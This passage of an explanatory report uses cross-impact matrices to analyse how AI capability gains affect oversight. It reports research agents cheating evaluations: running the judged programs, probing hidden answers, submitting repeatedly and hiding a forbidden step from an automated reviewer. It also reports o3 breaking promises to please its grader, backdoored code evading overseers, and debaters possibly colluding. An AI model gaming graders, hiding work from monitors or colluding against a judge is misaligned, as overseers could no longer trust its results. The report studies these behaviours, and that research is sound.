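Here m_G and m_H are the game points each role gains per point of general ability, and a_G and a_H are the starting levels. A wider gap hurts the Guard whenever Houdini benefits from extra ability. If both models improve equally, the Guard gains when m_G is larger than m_H and loses when m_G is smaller.

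In an invented example, the two sides start with even chances, m_G is 1 and m_H is 0.5. If both models gain 200 points of general ability, the Guard's chance of winning rises to 64 percent. If only the overseen model gains them, it falls to 36 percent. If the two values are swapped, as in a game like Backdoor Code, the Guard's chance falls to 36 percent even when both models improve equally. An expert could therefore give a fairly confident negative score to a widening gap between overseer and overseen, but the score for general progress depends on the task.

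The Backdoor Code result may be less alarming than it looks. More capable Houdinis did better mainly because more of their flawed programs worked. Among working programs, theirs were no more likely to fool the Guard. Their advantage may disappear once nearly every model can write working code.

All four games are also much simpler than real oversight. The models played villains as instructed, and they included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Engels and colleagues say people could often spot the backdoors easily.

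### Chains of overseers and debates

Developers might avoid a large capability gap between overseer and model by working in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger model. Every step has to succeed, so if each of three steps works 90 percent of the time, the whole chain works about 73 percent of the time.

In Engels and colleagues' calculations, such chains sometimes raise the chance of success from about 5 percent to about 95 percent, but they help only if the task favours the overseer. When Houdini has the advantage over a Guard of equal ability, a single step works best, because each extra step adds another chance to fail. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, so a real chain could be weaker if one overseer passes a flaw on to the next.

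Debate, proposed in 2018, is meant to make the overseer's task easier by giving each debater a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In an early test of a simpler approach, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people could chat with an unreliable model while they worked on difficult questions. The participants did substantially better than the model alone and than they had done without it. Experiments in 2024 found that interacting with a stronger model can improve a judge's accuracy. Engels and colleagues found that more capable judges did better on three of four sets of questions, while results on the fourth were mostly flat.

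More recent work looks at how debate could fail as debaters get stronger. A capable debater might build an "obfuscated argument", which contains an error that is very hard to locate. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Brown-Cohen and colleagues of when debates that break a question into smaller ones remain reliable despite such arguments. Engels and colleagues mention another danger, that two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. Whether stronger debaters help or hurt may therefore depend on the rules of the debate and whether the debaters really compete.

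Oversight also affects capabilities. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that a weaker system that can judge a stronger one accurately can also give feedback that improves the stronger system. The paper cites several cases in which small, specialised checking models improved a strong model's performance. This justifies a positive score from oversight to capabilities, at least for tasks on which developers can train models with the overseer's judgements.

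### AI agents as researchers on oversight

Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of the problem of training a model that is smarter than its supervisors. A weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and a strong model learns from those labels. Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

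If the weak teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the student would reach 80 percent with correct labels, a PGR of 0.5 means the student reaches 70 percent. OpenAI researchers introduced this setup in 2023.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem of weak-to-strong supervision to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, and their best result was a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using about 800 hours of combined working time at a cost of roughly $18,000.

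This looks like strong support for a positive score from AI research ability to oversight research, but several details weaken it:

- Both models were small. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion.
- The agents could submit as many solutions as they liked and see the score each time, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test.
- One of two representative methods also worked on mathematics and coding. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding.
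- When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they did not get enough information out of the model, and that the method itself may still be sound.

The agents also cheated. On coding problems, some ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks, and when they patched them, the agents found new ones.

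Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. That seems right for problems with a known answer. They could calculate the PGR because they had the correct labels, but the overseers of a model that exceeds human ability would often have none. The experiment therefore supports a positive score for research that people can grade, but gives much weaker support for a positive score on the problem that the research is meant to solve.

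### How interpretability helps oversight

One of the agents' methods offers direct evidence for the link from interpretability to oversight. It used a probe to find, without labels, a direction in the strong model's internal activity that seemed to track which answers were correct. It then gave more weight to the weak teacher's labels where the probe agreed with them. Together with several other techniques, this produced a PGR of 0.93.

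An overseer who can read a stronger model's internal activity thus has a source of information that does not depend on the model's answers. Google DeepMind's 2025 overview of its safety plans, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, makes the same connection in general terms, treating interpretability as a way to make oversight and other safeguards more effective.

The score should probably be small for now. Wen and colleagues do not report how much of the 0.93 came from the probe. Two other methods scored about the same, with 0.78 for one that used only the strong model's outputs and 0.75 for one that used its internal representations.

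### Alignment failures that benchmarks can measure

The agents have done better on problems with established tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten failures in small models. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and received a score, repeating this for up to 48 hours. The score was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed, averaged across several benchmarks so that failing on any one made the whole score zero.

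The best methods closed 96 percent of the gap for reward hacking, 82 percent for deception and 26 percent for sycophancy. For each failure, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on their own ideas. The agents' best methods outperformed theirs, and the agents took six hours on average to overtake the best human ideas. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not direct. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

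In a further test, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the trained model came close to the released model's scores on the ten failures. This result is more encouraging than the attempt to transfer a weak-to-strong method to Claude Sonnet 4, although the test covers only failures that the benchmarks can measure.

Monitors detected cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4 percent). Some agents submitted the same method repeatedly in the hope of a lucky score, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. These figures exclude any cheating that the monitors missed.

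Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they could use an objective benchmark to measure whether a fix works. They describe research on scalable oversight as harder to supervise, since people could misjudge an agent's work and miss its errors. More capable research agents should therefore help with familiar, measurable failures first. A matrix with one descriptor for "alignment research" would hide this difference between research areas.

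Even when a failure can be measured, a better score may have more than one explanation. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, notes that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game alignment benchmarks. Unseen tests reduce this concern, but they still only measure how a model behaves when tested.

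### How far AI has automated AI research

Anthropic says automating alignment research is becoming more important because AI is beginning to build itself and safety research has to keep pace. The urgency depends on how much of AI research in general has been handed over to AI. In September 2026 the company estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

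A larger share of the work for AI does not have to mean faster progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at the pace itself. It estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this:

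- Scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.
- With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4.
- METR's guess, which it calls substantially uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

If 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 came from AI, progress would have sped up by just under a fifth without AI. Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, also found acceleration on three of four measures but linked it to the arrival of reasoning models, which improve roughly two to three times as fast as other models. This explanation is compatible with METR's, since AI may have helped to build the reasoning models, but a faster trend alone is not enough to identify its cause.

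Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders cannot read its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

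Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant acceleration in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use different measures, so their results may conflict less than they seem to. In a cross-impact matrix, it is safest to treat the effect of automation on the pace of capabilities research as positive at Anthropic and uncertain elsewhere.

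None of these figures measures the pace of alignment research, which Chan and colleagues think may be harder to speed up. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and automated alignment research also works best on such tasks.

### Models that learn to please their grader

Reinforcement learning has contributed a great deal to recent capabilities. The rewards come from a grader, often automated, and developers hope that the model learns to do the task well. It could instead learn to work out what will score well, and as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, nobody could tell the difference by watching the model.

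In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate these possibilities. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

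| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The models' tendency to side with the grader also increased during training across 14 coding tests, though its strength varied by test. Their choices changed comparatively little when the invented documents described a conflict between users and developers and left out the grader. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

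The later version was also more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model like this may behave very well under a grader that is present, accurate and hard to fool. Højmark and colleagues worry about cases where nobody is checking or the grader rewards work that only looks correct. Good results in an alignment test would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves outside it. Further training might also teach the model only which behaviour gets rewarded in that setting.

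This supports a negative score for the effect of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning on scalable oversight, provided that oversight is weak or absent in some situations. The evidence is fairly strong because the researchers changed the models' beliefs and observed the effect. But it comes mainly from one training run, and o3 is an older model. Safety training might reduce the effect or teach models to hide it. Some models also already recognise such experiments as tests and choose the answer they think the evaluators want.

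Interpretability might help here. Højmark and colleagues describe evidence that existing models can reason about graders in their internal activity without this appearing in their written reasoning.

### Safety that rests on limited capabilities

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. Its argument about misalignment begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. The review was relatively lightweight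 and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

If they are right, passing a capability milestone could raise the risk sharply even if no alignment technique gets worse. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how:

Risk = P(model could cause a catastrophe) × P(it tries) × P(safeguards fail)

Suppose these probabilities are 1, 10 and 50 percent before the milestone, which makes the risk 0.05 percent. If the milestone raises the first probability to 50 percent and doesn't change the others, the risk becomes 2.5 percent, 50 times as high. To keep the risk at 0.05 percent, the combined effectiveness of alignment training and safeguards would have to increase 50-fold.

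The absence of a catastrophe so far is therefore weak evidence that alignment techniques work, and experts who rely on it would score them too highly. Improving these techniques may appear to make little difference before the milestone and matter a great deal after it.

Developers might also pass a milestone without noticing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different danger, AI speeding up AI research. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

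### Entries for oversight and automated research

| If this happens | Effect on | Sign | Third factor or limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overseen model gains ability and the overseer does not | Scalable oversight | Negative | Smaller effect if extra ability hardly helps evasion | Four games with models from 2025 or earlier |
| Overseer and overseen improve equally | Scalable oversight | Conditional | Positive in three games, negative for hidden flaws in code | The same four games |
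| Debaters become stronger | Scalable oversight | Conditional | Rules of the debate; whether debaters compete or cooperate | Experiments with weaker models, and theory |
| Interpretability advances | Scalable oversight | Positive, probably small | Methods without access to internal activity also did well | One experiment that combined several techniques |
| Scalable oversight improves | Capabilities | Positive, conditional | Developers must use the judgements for training | Several cases with small checking models |
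| AI agents can do research | Reduction of familiar alignment failures | Positive, conditional | Needs tests that agents cannot easily game | Experiments on ten failures |
| AI agents can do research | Research on scalable oversight | Positive, conditional | People must be able to grade the results | One experiment, with no clear gain at production scale |
| AI leads more AI research | Pace of capabilities research | Positive, size disputed | Differs between companies and measures | METR's estimate for Anthropic; Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration |
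| Developers use more reinforcement learning for capabilities | Scalable oversight | Negative, conditional | Weak or absent graders; effect of safety training unknown | Controlled experiment on one training run |
| Models become able to do serious covert harm | Risk of catastrophe | Strongly positive | Quality of alignment training and safeguards | Judgement of METR's reviewers |

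## Can a matrix of pairwise scores express these dependencies?

A cross-impact matrix scores developments only in pairs, but many effects of capability advances on alignment techniques depend on a third factor, such as whether people can grade the work of AI research agents.

A matrix of pairwise scores handles feedback and indirect effects well, and it can represent requirements that must all be met at once if the analyst chooses the scores carefully. It can represent an effect whose direction depends on a third factor only if the analyst adds a descriptor. Even if every score has the right sign, the matrix can produce the wrong scenarios, because the outcome may depend on whether one score is 1 or 3.

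### A matrix worked by hand

A matrix of three descriptors with two states each is small enough to work through completely. AI does either part or most of AI research, interpretability tools are either partial or reliable, and oversight either lags or keeps pace. The scores below are invented. Each score is the effect on a descriptor's second state, and the first state always receives the opposite score.

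| If this happens | AI does most research | Interpretability is reliable | Oversight keeps pace |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI does part of AI research | | -1 | +1 |
| AI does most of it | | +2 | -2 |
| Interpretability is partial | 0 | | -2 |
| Interpretability is reliable | 0 | | +3 |
| Oversight lags | -1 | 0 | |
| Oversight keeps pace | +1 | 0 | |

The scores are based on the assumptions that extensive automation supplies labour for interpretability research but makes oversight harder, that reliable interpretability helps overseers, and that companies automate more when oversight keeps pace.

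Three descriptors with two states each give eight scenarios. In the next table, a total above zero supports a descriptor's second state and a total below zero supports its first. A scenario is consistent if each descriptor is in the state its total supports.

| AI's share of research | Interpretability | Oversight | Total for "most" | Total for "reliable" | Total for "keeps pace" | Descriptors in the wrong state |
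|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Part | Partial | Lags | -1 | -1 | -1 | None |
| Part | Partial | Keeps pace | +1 | -1 | -1 | Automation, oversight |
| Part | Reliable | Lags | -1 | -1 | +4 | Interpretability, oversight |
| Part | Reliable | Keeps pace | +1 | -1 | +4 | Automation, interpretability |
| Most | Partial | Lags | -1 | +2 | -4 | Automation, interpretability |
| Most | Partial | Keeps pace | +1 | +2 | -4 | Interpretability, oversight |
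| Most | Reliable | Lags | -1 | +2 | +1 | Automation, oversight |
| Most | Reliable | Keeps pace | +1 | +2 | +1 | None |

Two scenarios are consistent, and each sustains itself. In the unfavourable one, weak interpretability limits oversight, poor oversight makes companies cautious about automation, and limited automation keeps interpretability weak. In the favourable one, AI does most of the research and makes interpretability reliable, which more than offsets the extra work for overseers.

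### One disputed score decides the outcome

Suppose a second expert agrees with every score except the +3 for the effect of reliable interpretability on oversight, which they would change to +1. Oversight's total in the favourable scenario then falls from +1 to -1, so oversight no longer keeps pace there. If it lags instead, companies cut back on automation, so that combination isn't consistent either, and the unfavourable scenario is the only consistent one left.

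Competition might push companies to automate research regardless of the state of oversight. An analyst can represent this with a descriptor that has only one state, "competition is intense", which adds 2 to the total for "AI does most research". Lagging oversight subtracts only 1, so AI now does most of the research in every consistent scenario. The table shows how competition and the disputed score combine.

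| Effect of reliable interpretability on oversight | Consistent scenarios without competition | Consistent scenarios with competition |
|---:|---|---|
| +3 | Part, partial, lags; and most, reliable, keeps pace | Most, reliable, keeps pace |
| +2 | The same two, but oversight is tied in the second | Most, reliable, with oversight either keeping pace or lagging |
| +1 | Part, partial, lags | Most, reliable, lags |

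The two experts would give opposite advice. With a score of +3, competition removes the only scenario in which oversight lags, so a reader might conclude that a race to automate research is good for safety. With +1, competition leaves only a scenario in which AI does most of the research and people can't keep up with it, which is probably more dangerous than the scenario it replaces. With +2, the matrix doesn't determine whether oversight keeps up.

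Existing evidence can't settle this disagreement. The experiments on weak-to-strong supervision suggested that interpretability helps oversight only a little for now, which supports a score of +1. But the experiments used partial tools, and the disputed score is for reliable tools that do not exist yet.

Govorukha, Kunz and Mayer (2018) point out in *Application of the Analytic Hierarchy Process to Facilitate Implementation* that scenarios generally depend on the weights experts assign, which they consider especially important in large matrices. They ask experts to compare the descriptors in pairs and rate each one's importance in the whole system. The experts then score the individual influences without having to think about overall importance. The paper applies this approach to scenarios of the European electricity market up to 2050.

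Such ratings would make the experts' scores more comparable, but they would not resolve the example, which depends on whether reliable interpretability helps oversight more than automation harms it. An expert could rate automation as the more important development overall and still believe that interpretability matters more for oversight.

Another approach is to record how unsure the experts are about each score. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) gives every cell a standard deviation, which is smaller where confidence is higher. If the +3 had a standard deviation of 1 and the analyst recalculated the matrix many times with normally distributed errors, the score would fall below 2 in about 16 percent of runs, and the favourable scenario would disappear. If the -2 for automation were also this uncertain, the scenario would disappear in about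 24 percent of runs. These percentages reflect the experts' uncertainty about two scores, not the chance that oversight will fail, but they would at least show that the favourable scenario is fragile.

### What it means to add up rough scores

CIB adds the scores as if the step from 1 to 2 were as large as the step from 2 to 3. Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld (2026) observe in *Beyond Consistent Scenarios* that experts usually mean only that a 3 is stronger than a 2 and a 2 is stronger than a 1. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the consistent scenarios, but stretching one part of the scale more than another can.

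The three-descriptor matrix happens to avoid this problem. Whenever influences oppose each other, the calculation compares only two scores, such as the 3 for interpretability and the 2 for automation, and the larger one determines the result regardless of the size of the gap.

A third influence on oversight would change that. If models' written reasoning also became less informative, an expert might subtract another 1 from oversight, making the total in the favourable scenario 3 - 2 - 1 = 0. Whether oversight keeps pace would then depend on whether one strong influence outweighs a moderate and a weak one together, which experts have not judged if they have only ranked the influences. Many totals in a matrix with ten descriptors will probably involve such comparisons.

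### Indirect effects and double counting

In the worked example, more automation improves oversight overall, although the experts scored its direct effect as harmful. When AI goes from doing part of the research to doing most of it, automation's direct effect on oversight falls from +1 to -2. But interpretability also becomes reliable, and its effect on oversight rises from -2 to +3, so oversight's total rises from -1 to +1.

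An expert who already has this overall improvement in mind might enter +1 for automation's effect on oversight instead of -2. That would count the benefit of interpretability twice and raise oversight's total in the favourable scenario from +1 to +4. Even if the disputed score were +1, the total would be +2 and the favourable scenario would still hold, so the mistake would hide the disagreement that matters most. Experts can check for this mistake by asking what automation would do to oversight if interpretability did not change.

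Ross and colleagues warn that matrix scores can mislead people looking for the factors with the most influence on a system, because each score covers only one direct link. Pressure on a descriptor may even reverse its own effect after passing through the rest of the network. They propose a measure that adds up all direct and indirect chains of influence around a consistent scenario. Its mathematics comes from input-output models, which economists use to trace how a change in one industry spreads to others. They apply the measure to a matrix with 15 descriptors on the transition to low-carbon energy.

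The measure requires the analyst to shrink all the scores by a common factor, so that disturbances die out instead of growing forever. This step can affect the answer. The strength of an indirect chain is the product of its links, so shrinking the scores weakens long chains more than direct links. In the favourable scenario of the worked example, automation affects oversight as follows:

| All scores multiplied by | Direct effect | Effect through interpretability | Sum |
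|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1/2 | -1 | 1 × 1.5 = +1.5 | +0.5 |
| 1/4 | -0.5 | 0.5 × 0.75 = +0.375 | -0.125 |

The feedback from oversight to automation changes the size of these sums but not their signs. Both versions of the matrix have the same consistent scenarios, yet automation appears to help oversight in one and harm it in the other. The measure may still help compare descriptors within one matrix, but an analyst should check that its signs do not depend on the factor.

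### Thresholds

A threshold in a single capability is easy to represent because every state has its own scores, which do not have to follow a steady trend. If experts think automation helps oversight until AI does most of the research and then harms it, they can define three states of automation and enter +1, +1 and -2.

The boundaries between the states still matter. Suppose the harm begins when AI does 80 percent of the research, but the experts define "most" as anything above half. The matrix will then have the same scores for 55 percent as for 95 percent. Moving the boundary to 80 percent would fix this for oversight, but interpretability may benefit from automation well before that point. The experts would then need another state, with a new row of scores for every other descriptor.

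Middle states of an affected descriptor cause a less obvious problem. An analyst might add the state "patchy" between "lags" and "keeps pace", and score every influence on it as 0. If the total for "keeps pace" is S, the total for "lags" is -S and the total for "patchy" is 0, so "patchy" can tie with the other two states but never beat both. Two strong influences that nearly cancel out would push oversight to one extreme, when most people would expect a mediocre result.

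Constant support for the middle state solves this. If "patchy" always receives 1.5, it wins whenever S is between -1.5 and 1.5. Oversight would then be patchy in the favourable scenario, where the total is +1. However, the analyst has to choose this constant, and its size determines how often oversight is patchy.

### Techniques that help and harm at once

A matrix can represent a development that helps one alignment technique and harms another, because the two effects have separate cells. It can also represent the feedback between oversight and automation for the same reason.

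Helpful and harmful effects on the same technique are harder to handle, because one cell has to contain their net effect. In Chan and colleagues' oversight gap, for example, automation could both free up time for review and create more work to check. A score of -2 could come from an expert who expects moderate harm and no benefit, or from one who expects great harm and a sizeable benefit. If the two effects cancel out, the expert enters 0, which is also the score for no effect.

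The analyst can separate the effects by placing two descriptors between automation and oversight, one for the amount of work that needs checking and one for the capacity to check it. Automation increases both, but more work makes oversight harder while more capacity makes it easier. A company thinking of hiring more reviewers could then raise only the capacity and recalculate. This takes more scores, but the extra questions are about things experts can picture.

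### Requirements that must hold together

Some alignment techniques work only if several conditions hold at once. For example, AI agents might solve problems in scalable oversight if they are capable researchers and people can grade their work. It may seem that no pair of scores could express this, because neither condition helps without the other.

Weimer-Jehle shows that CIB can represent such a joint requirement, which logicians call AND. A missing condition has to count for more than a fulfilled one:

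| If this happens | Agents solve oversight problems |
|---|---:|
| Agents are capable researchers | +1 |
| Agents are not | -2 |
| People can grade the results | +1 |
| People cannot | -2 |

As before, failure receives the opposite scores. If both conditions hold, the total is +2 and the agents succeed. If one is missing, the total is -1, and if both are missing, it is -4. To make either condition enough, an analyst can use +2 for a fulfilled condition and -1 for a missing one, which gives +1 when only one holds.

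The penalty for a missing condition must grow with the number of conditions. If three conditions must all hold and each contributes +1, a missing one must score -3, because the other two still add up to +2. Four conditions would require -4, which is outside the usual scale but still allowed.

As with any prerequisite in CIB, other support can outweigh a missing condition. If generous funding added 2 to the total for success, the agents would succeed even when people can't grade the results, because 1 - 2 + 2 = +1. The penalty therefore has to exceed all the support the outcome could receive from other sources. An expert who considers only grading and agents cannot know how large that support could be, and the analyst has to recheck the penalty whenever a descriptor is added.

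In probabilistic variants, joint causes lead to errors in the probabilities. Panula-Ontto gives an example with three independent causes with probabilities of 40, 50 and 60 percent. The effect has a 99 percent chance if all three occur, 12.5 percent if two occur, 5 percent if one occurs and 1 percent if none does. Averaged over all combinations, its probability is about 19 percent. Considered one at a time, the causes raise this to 37, 31.5 and 27.6 percent respectively.

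A simulation could start from 19 percent and multiply the odds whenever one of the causes occurs. It would give only about 66 percent instead of 99 when all three causes occur, and between 43 and 54 percent instead of 12.5 when two do. For a safety measure that needs three conditions to hold, the simulation would greatly overestimate the protection when one of them is missing.

Panula-Ontto suggests letting an impact depend on several causes at once. In this version, the effect starts at a probability of 1 percent, each cause multiplies its odds by about 3.8, and having all three multiplies them by a further 176. The probability is then 12.5 percent with two causes and 99 percent with all three, as intended, but about 4 percent with one cause instead of the intended 5. Experts can use these joint impacts where they matter and describe the other dependencies in pairs.

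### Effects that change direction

Sometimes a technique works only if it matches the model. In Manek's study of test recognition, a probe worked best in the last layers of two fairly small Qwen models but in the first layers of the two largest. If we simplify this to whether a probe works or fails, a late-layer probe works only in the smaller models and an early-layer probe only in the larger ones.

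No choice of scores in a matrix with only these three descriptors can represent this. Let *late* and *early* stand for how much each position of the probe favours success over failure, *small* and *large* for how much each model size does, and *c* for all other influences. The matrix would have to satisfy four conditions:

- The late-layer probe works in the smaller model: late + small + c > 0
- The early-layer probe works in the larger model: early + large + c > 0
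- The late-layer probe fails in the larger model: late + large + c < 0
- The early-layer probe fails in the smaller model: early + small + c < 0

Adding the conditions for the two successes gives late + early + small + large + 2c > 0, and adding those for the two failures gives late + early + small + large + 2c < 0. The same sum cannot be both positive and negative, so no scores satisfy all four conditions. Allowing ties doesn't help, because every total would then have to be zero, and the matrix would support success and failure equally in all four cases.

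Pairwise probabilities can miss this dependency completely. Suppose the two probe positions are equally likely, the two model sizes are equally likely, and position is independent of size. The probe then works in half of all cases, half of the cases with a late-layer probe, and half of the cases with a larger model. All the cross-impact multipliers are therefore 1, which normally means that one development doesn't change the probability of another, even though position and size together determine whether the probe works.

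Some effects that never change direction are also impossible to express with pairwise scores. Suppose oversight keeps pace if debate works and judges are competent, or if interpretability is reliable and staff know how to use it. Each of these four conditions can only help. But oversight does not keep pace if debate works and interpretability is reliable while the judges and staff are inadequate, or the reverse. Together, the two sufficient pairs contain each condition once, and so do the two insufficient pairs, so adding the inequalities leads to the same contradiction.

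Two yes-or-no factors can determine a third in 16 ways, and additive scores can express 14 of them. The exceptions are where the third factor holds exactly when the first two match, or exactly when they differ. With three determining factors, additive scores can express 104 of 256 ways, and with four, 1,882 of 65,536, or less than 3 percent. Most of the remaining patterns are too strange for any expert to propose, so these shares are a poor guide to how often additive scores fail in practice, but they do show that failure gets more likely as more factors affect the same outcome.

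### Auxiliary descriptors and what they cost

An auxiliary descriptor can repair the matrix. It stands for a combination of other factors and has no separate meaning in the real world. In the probe example, one such descriptor is enough. It has the state "yes" if a late-layer probe meets a smaller model and "no" otherwise. This is a joint requirement, so the scores from the AND matrix put it in the right state. The probe's success then depends on three descriptors:

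| If this happens | Probe works |
|---|---:|
| Late-layer probe | -1 |
| Early-layer probe | +1 |
| Smaller model | -1 |
| Larger model | +1 |
| Auxiliary descriptor: yes | +3 |
| Auxiliary descriptor: no | -1 |

The total is +1 both for a late-layer probe in a smaller model (-1 - 1 + 3) and for an early-layer probe in a larger model (1 + 1 - 1). Both mismatches give -1, as they should.

These scores are correct, but no expert would have come up with them. The late-layer probe has a negative score even though it works well in smaller models. People who read the matrix to learn what the experts believe would be misled, which reduces some of the transparency that CIB's supporters value.

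A more readable solution is an auxiliary descriptor with four states, one for each combination of probe and model. Each factor state, such as the late-layer probe, gives +1 to the two combinations that include it, so the actual combination receives 2 and every other combination at most 1. Experts need to judge only whether the probe works in each of the four combinations, which they can do. But the number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no factor, so six factors that all affect one another's influence would require 64 judgements.

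In principle, such repairs can always succeed. By Weimer-Jehle's universality theorem, any system with a finite number of states has at least one CIB matrix that exactly reproduces its consistent scenarios, cycles and succession steps. The proof uses two small matrices, one for AND and one for NOT, which reverses a yes or a no. Combinations of AND and NOT can express every rule for turning yes-or-no inputs into yes-or-no outputs, so an analyst can encode the states of any finite system as yes-or-no values and connect enough of these matrices to reproduce its behaviour.

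The theorem guarantees only that a suitable matrix exists. Weimer-Jehle stresses that this matrix may need more descriptors and states than the original problem. To build it, the analyst must also know beforehand what each combination of factors leads to, and people usually turn to a cross-impact method because they don't know this. The theorem shows that adding up pairwise scores does not make CIB too limited in principle, but it does not help experts who have filled in an ordinary matrix and want to know whether they missed a joint effect.

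Looking for all possible joint effects would take a long time. With ten factors, each one could depend on 36 different pairs of others, which makes 360 potential joint effects to consider, as well as the 90 direct influences. Bayesian networks, which store a probability for every combination of an outcome's direct causes, include joint effects automatically but can require many more numbers. Panula-Ontto compares the two approaches for three example models:

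| Model | Numbers for a Bayesian network | Numbers for a cross-impact model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Few links | 102 | 120 |
| More complex links | 216 | 174 |
| More states per factor | 1,585 | 457 |

A Bayesian network might even take less work for a small alignment model with few links, provided the model has no feedback loops, which these networks normally do not allow.

According to *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems* (2024), researchers in many fields have tended to ignore interactions among three or more variables because these require more data and are harder to interpret, and because pairwise models have been "surprisingly successful". Panula-Ontto thinks that people can mostly break joint influences down into separate ones, and treats the example with three causes as a special case. Weimer-Jehle takes the problem more seriously in a 2023 book, which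 lists context-sensitive influences among the limitations of CIB and has a separate section on them.

The strength of a joint effect may not show whether an analyst can leave it out. *Higher-order interactions in ecology can be hidden in plain sight* (2026) compares simulated ecosystems that include joint effects among species with approximations that use only pairwise effects. In one system, the populations cycled, but the pairwise approximation settled at an equilibrium. In other systems where the joint effects had the same relative weight, about 0.18, the approximation was very accurate.

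Alignment experiments have identified several of the third factors, including whether people can grade an agent's results and whether a task favours the overseer or the system it oversees. An analyst could start by adding auxiliary descriptors for these factors, then check whether the consistent scenarios differ from those of the simple matrix.

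## Can experts, or AI models in their place, supply reliable scores?

Every auxiliary descriptor adds scores to a matrix that already takes a lot of work to fill in. Twelve descriptors form 132 directed pairs. If each descriptor has three states, each pair requires nine scores, for a total of 1,188. At one minute per score, an expert would need about 20 hours, and a minute is not long to decide, for example, whether partly automated AI research promotes reliable interpretability weakly or moderately.

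Analysts can cut the number of scores to 792 by making each group of three add up to zero, because the third score then follows from the other two. Experts can also skip pairs with no direct influence. If about half the pairs have one, as Weimer-Jehle found to be typical, roughly 400 judgements remain. For the same twelve factors, Salo and colleagues' probabilistic method would need 36 starting probabilities and 594 multipliers, since each multiplier is the same in both directions.

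Several people can also share the work. In a 2004–2005 project on energy innovation, ZIRIUS had four innovation experts and four energy experts develop the model in workshops. If twelve specialists each scored only the influences on their own descriptor, each would enter 99 scores. But each score would then come from only one person, so nobody would find out where the experts disagree.

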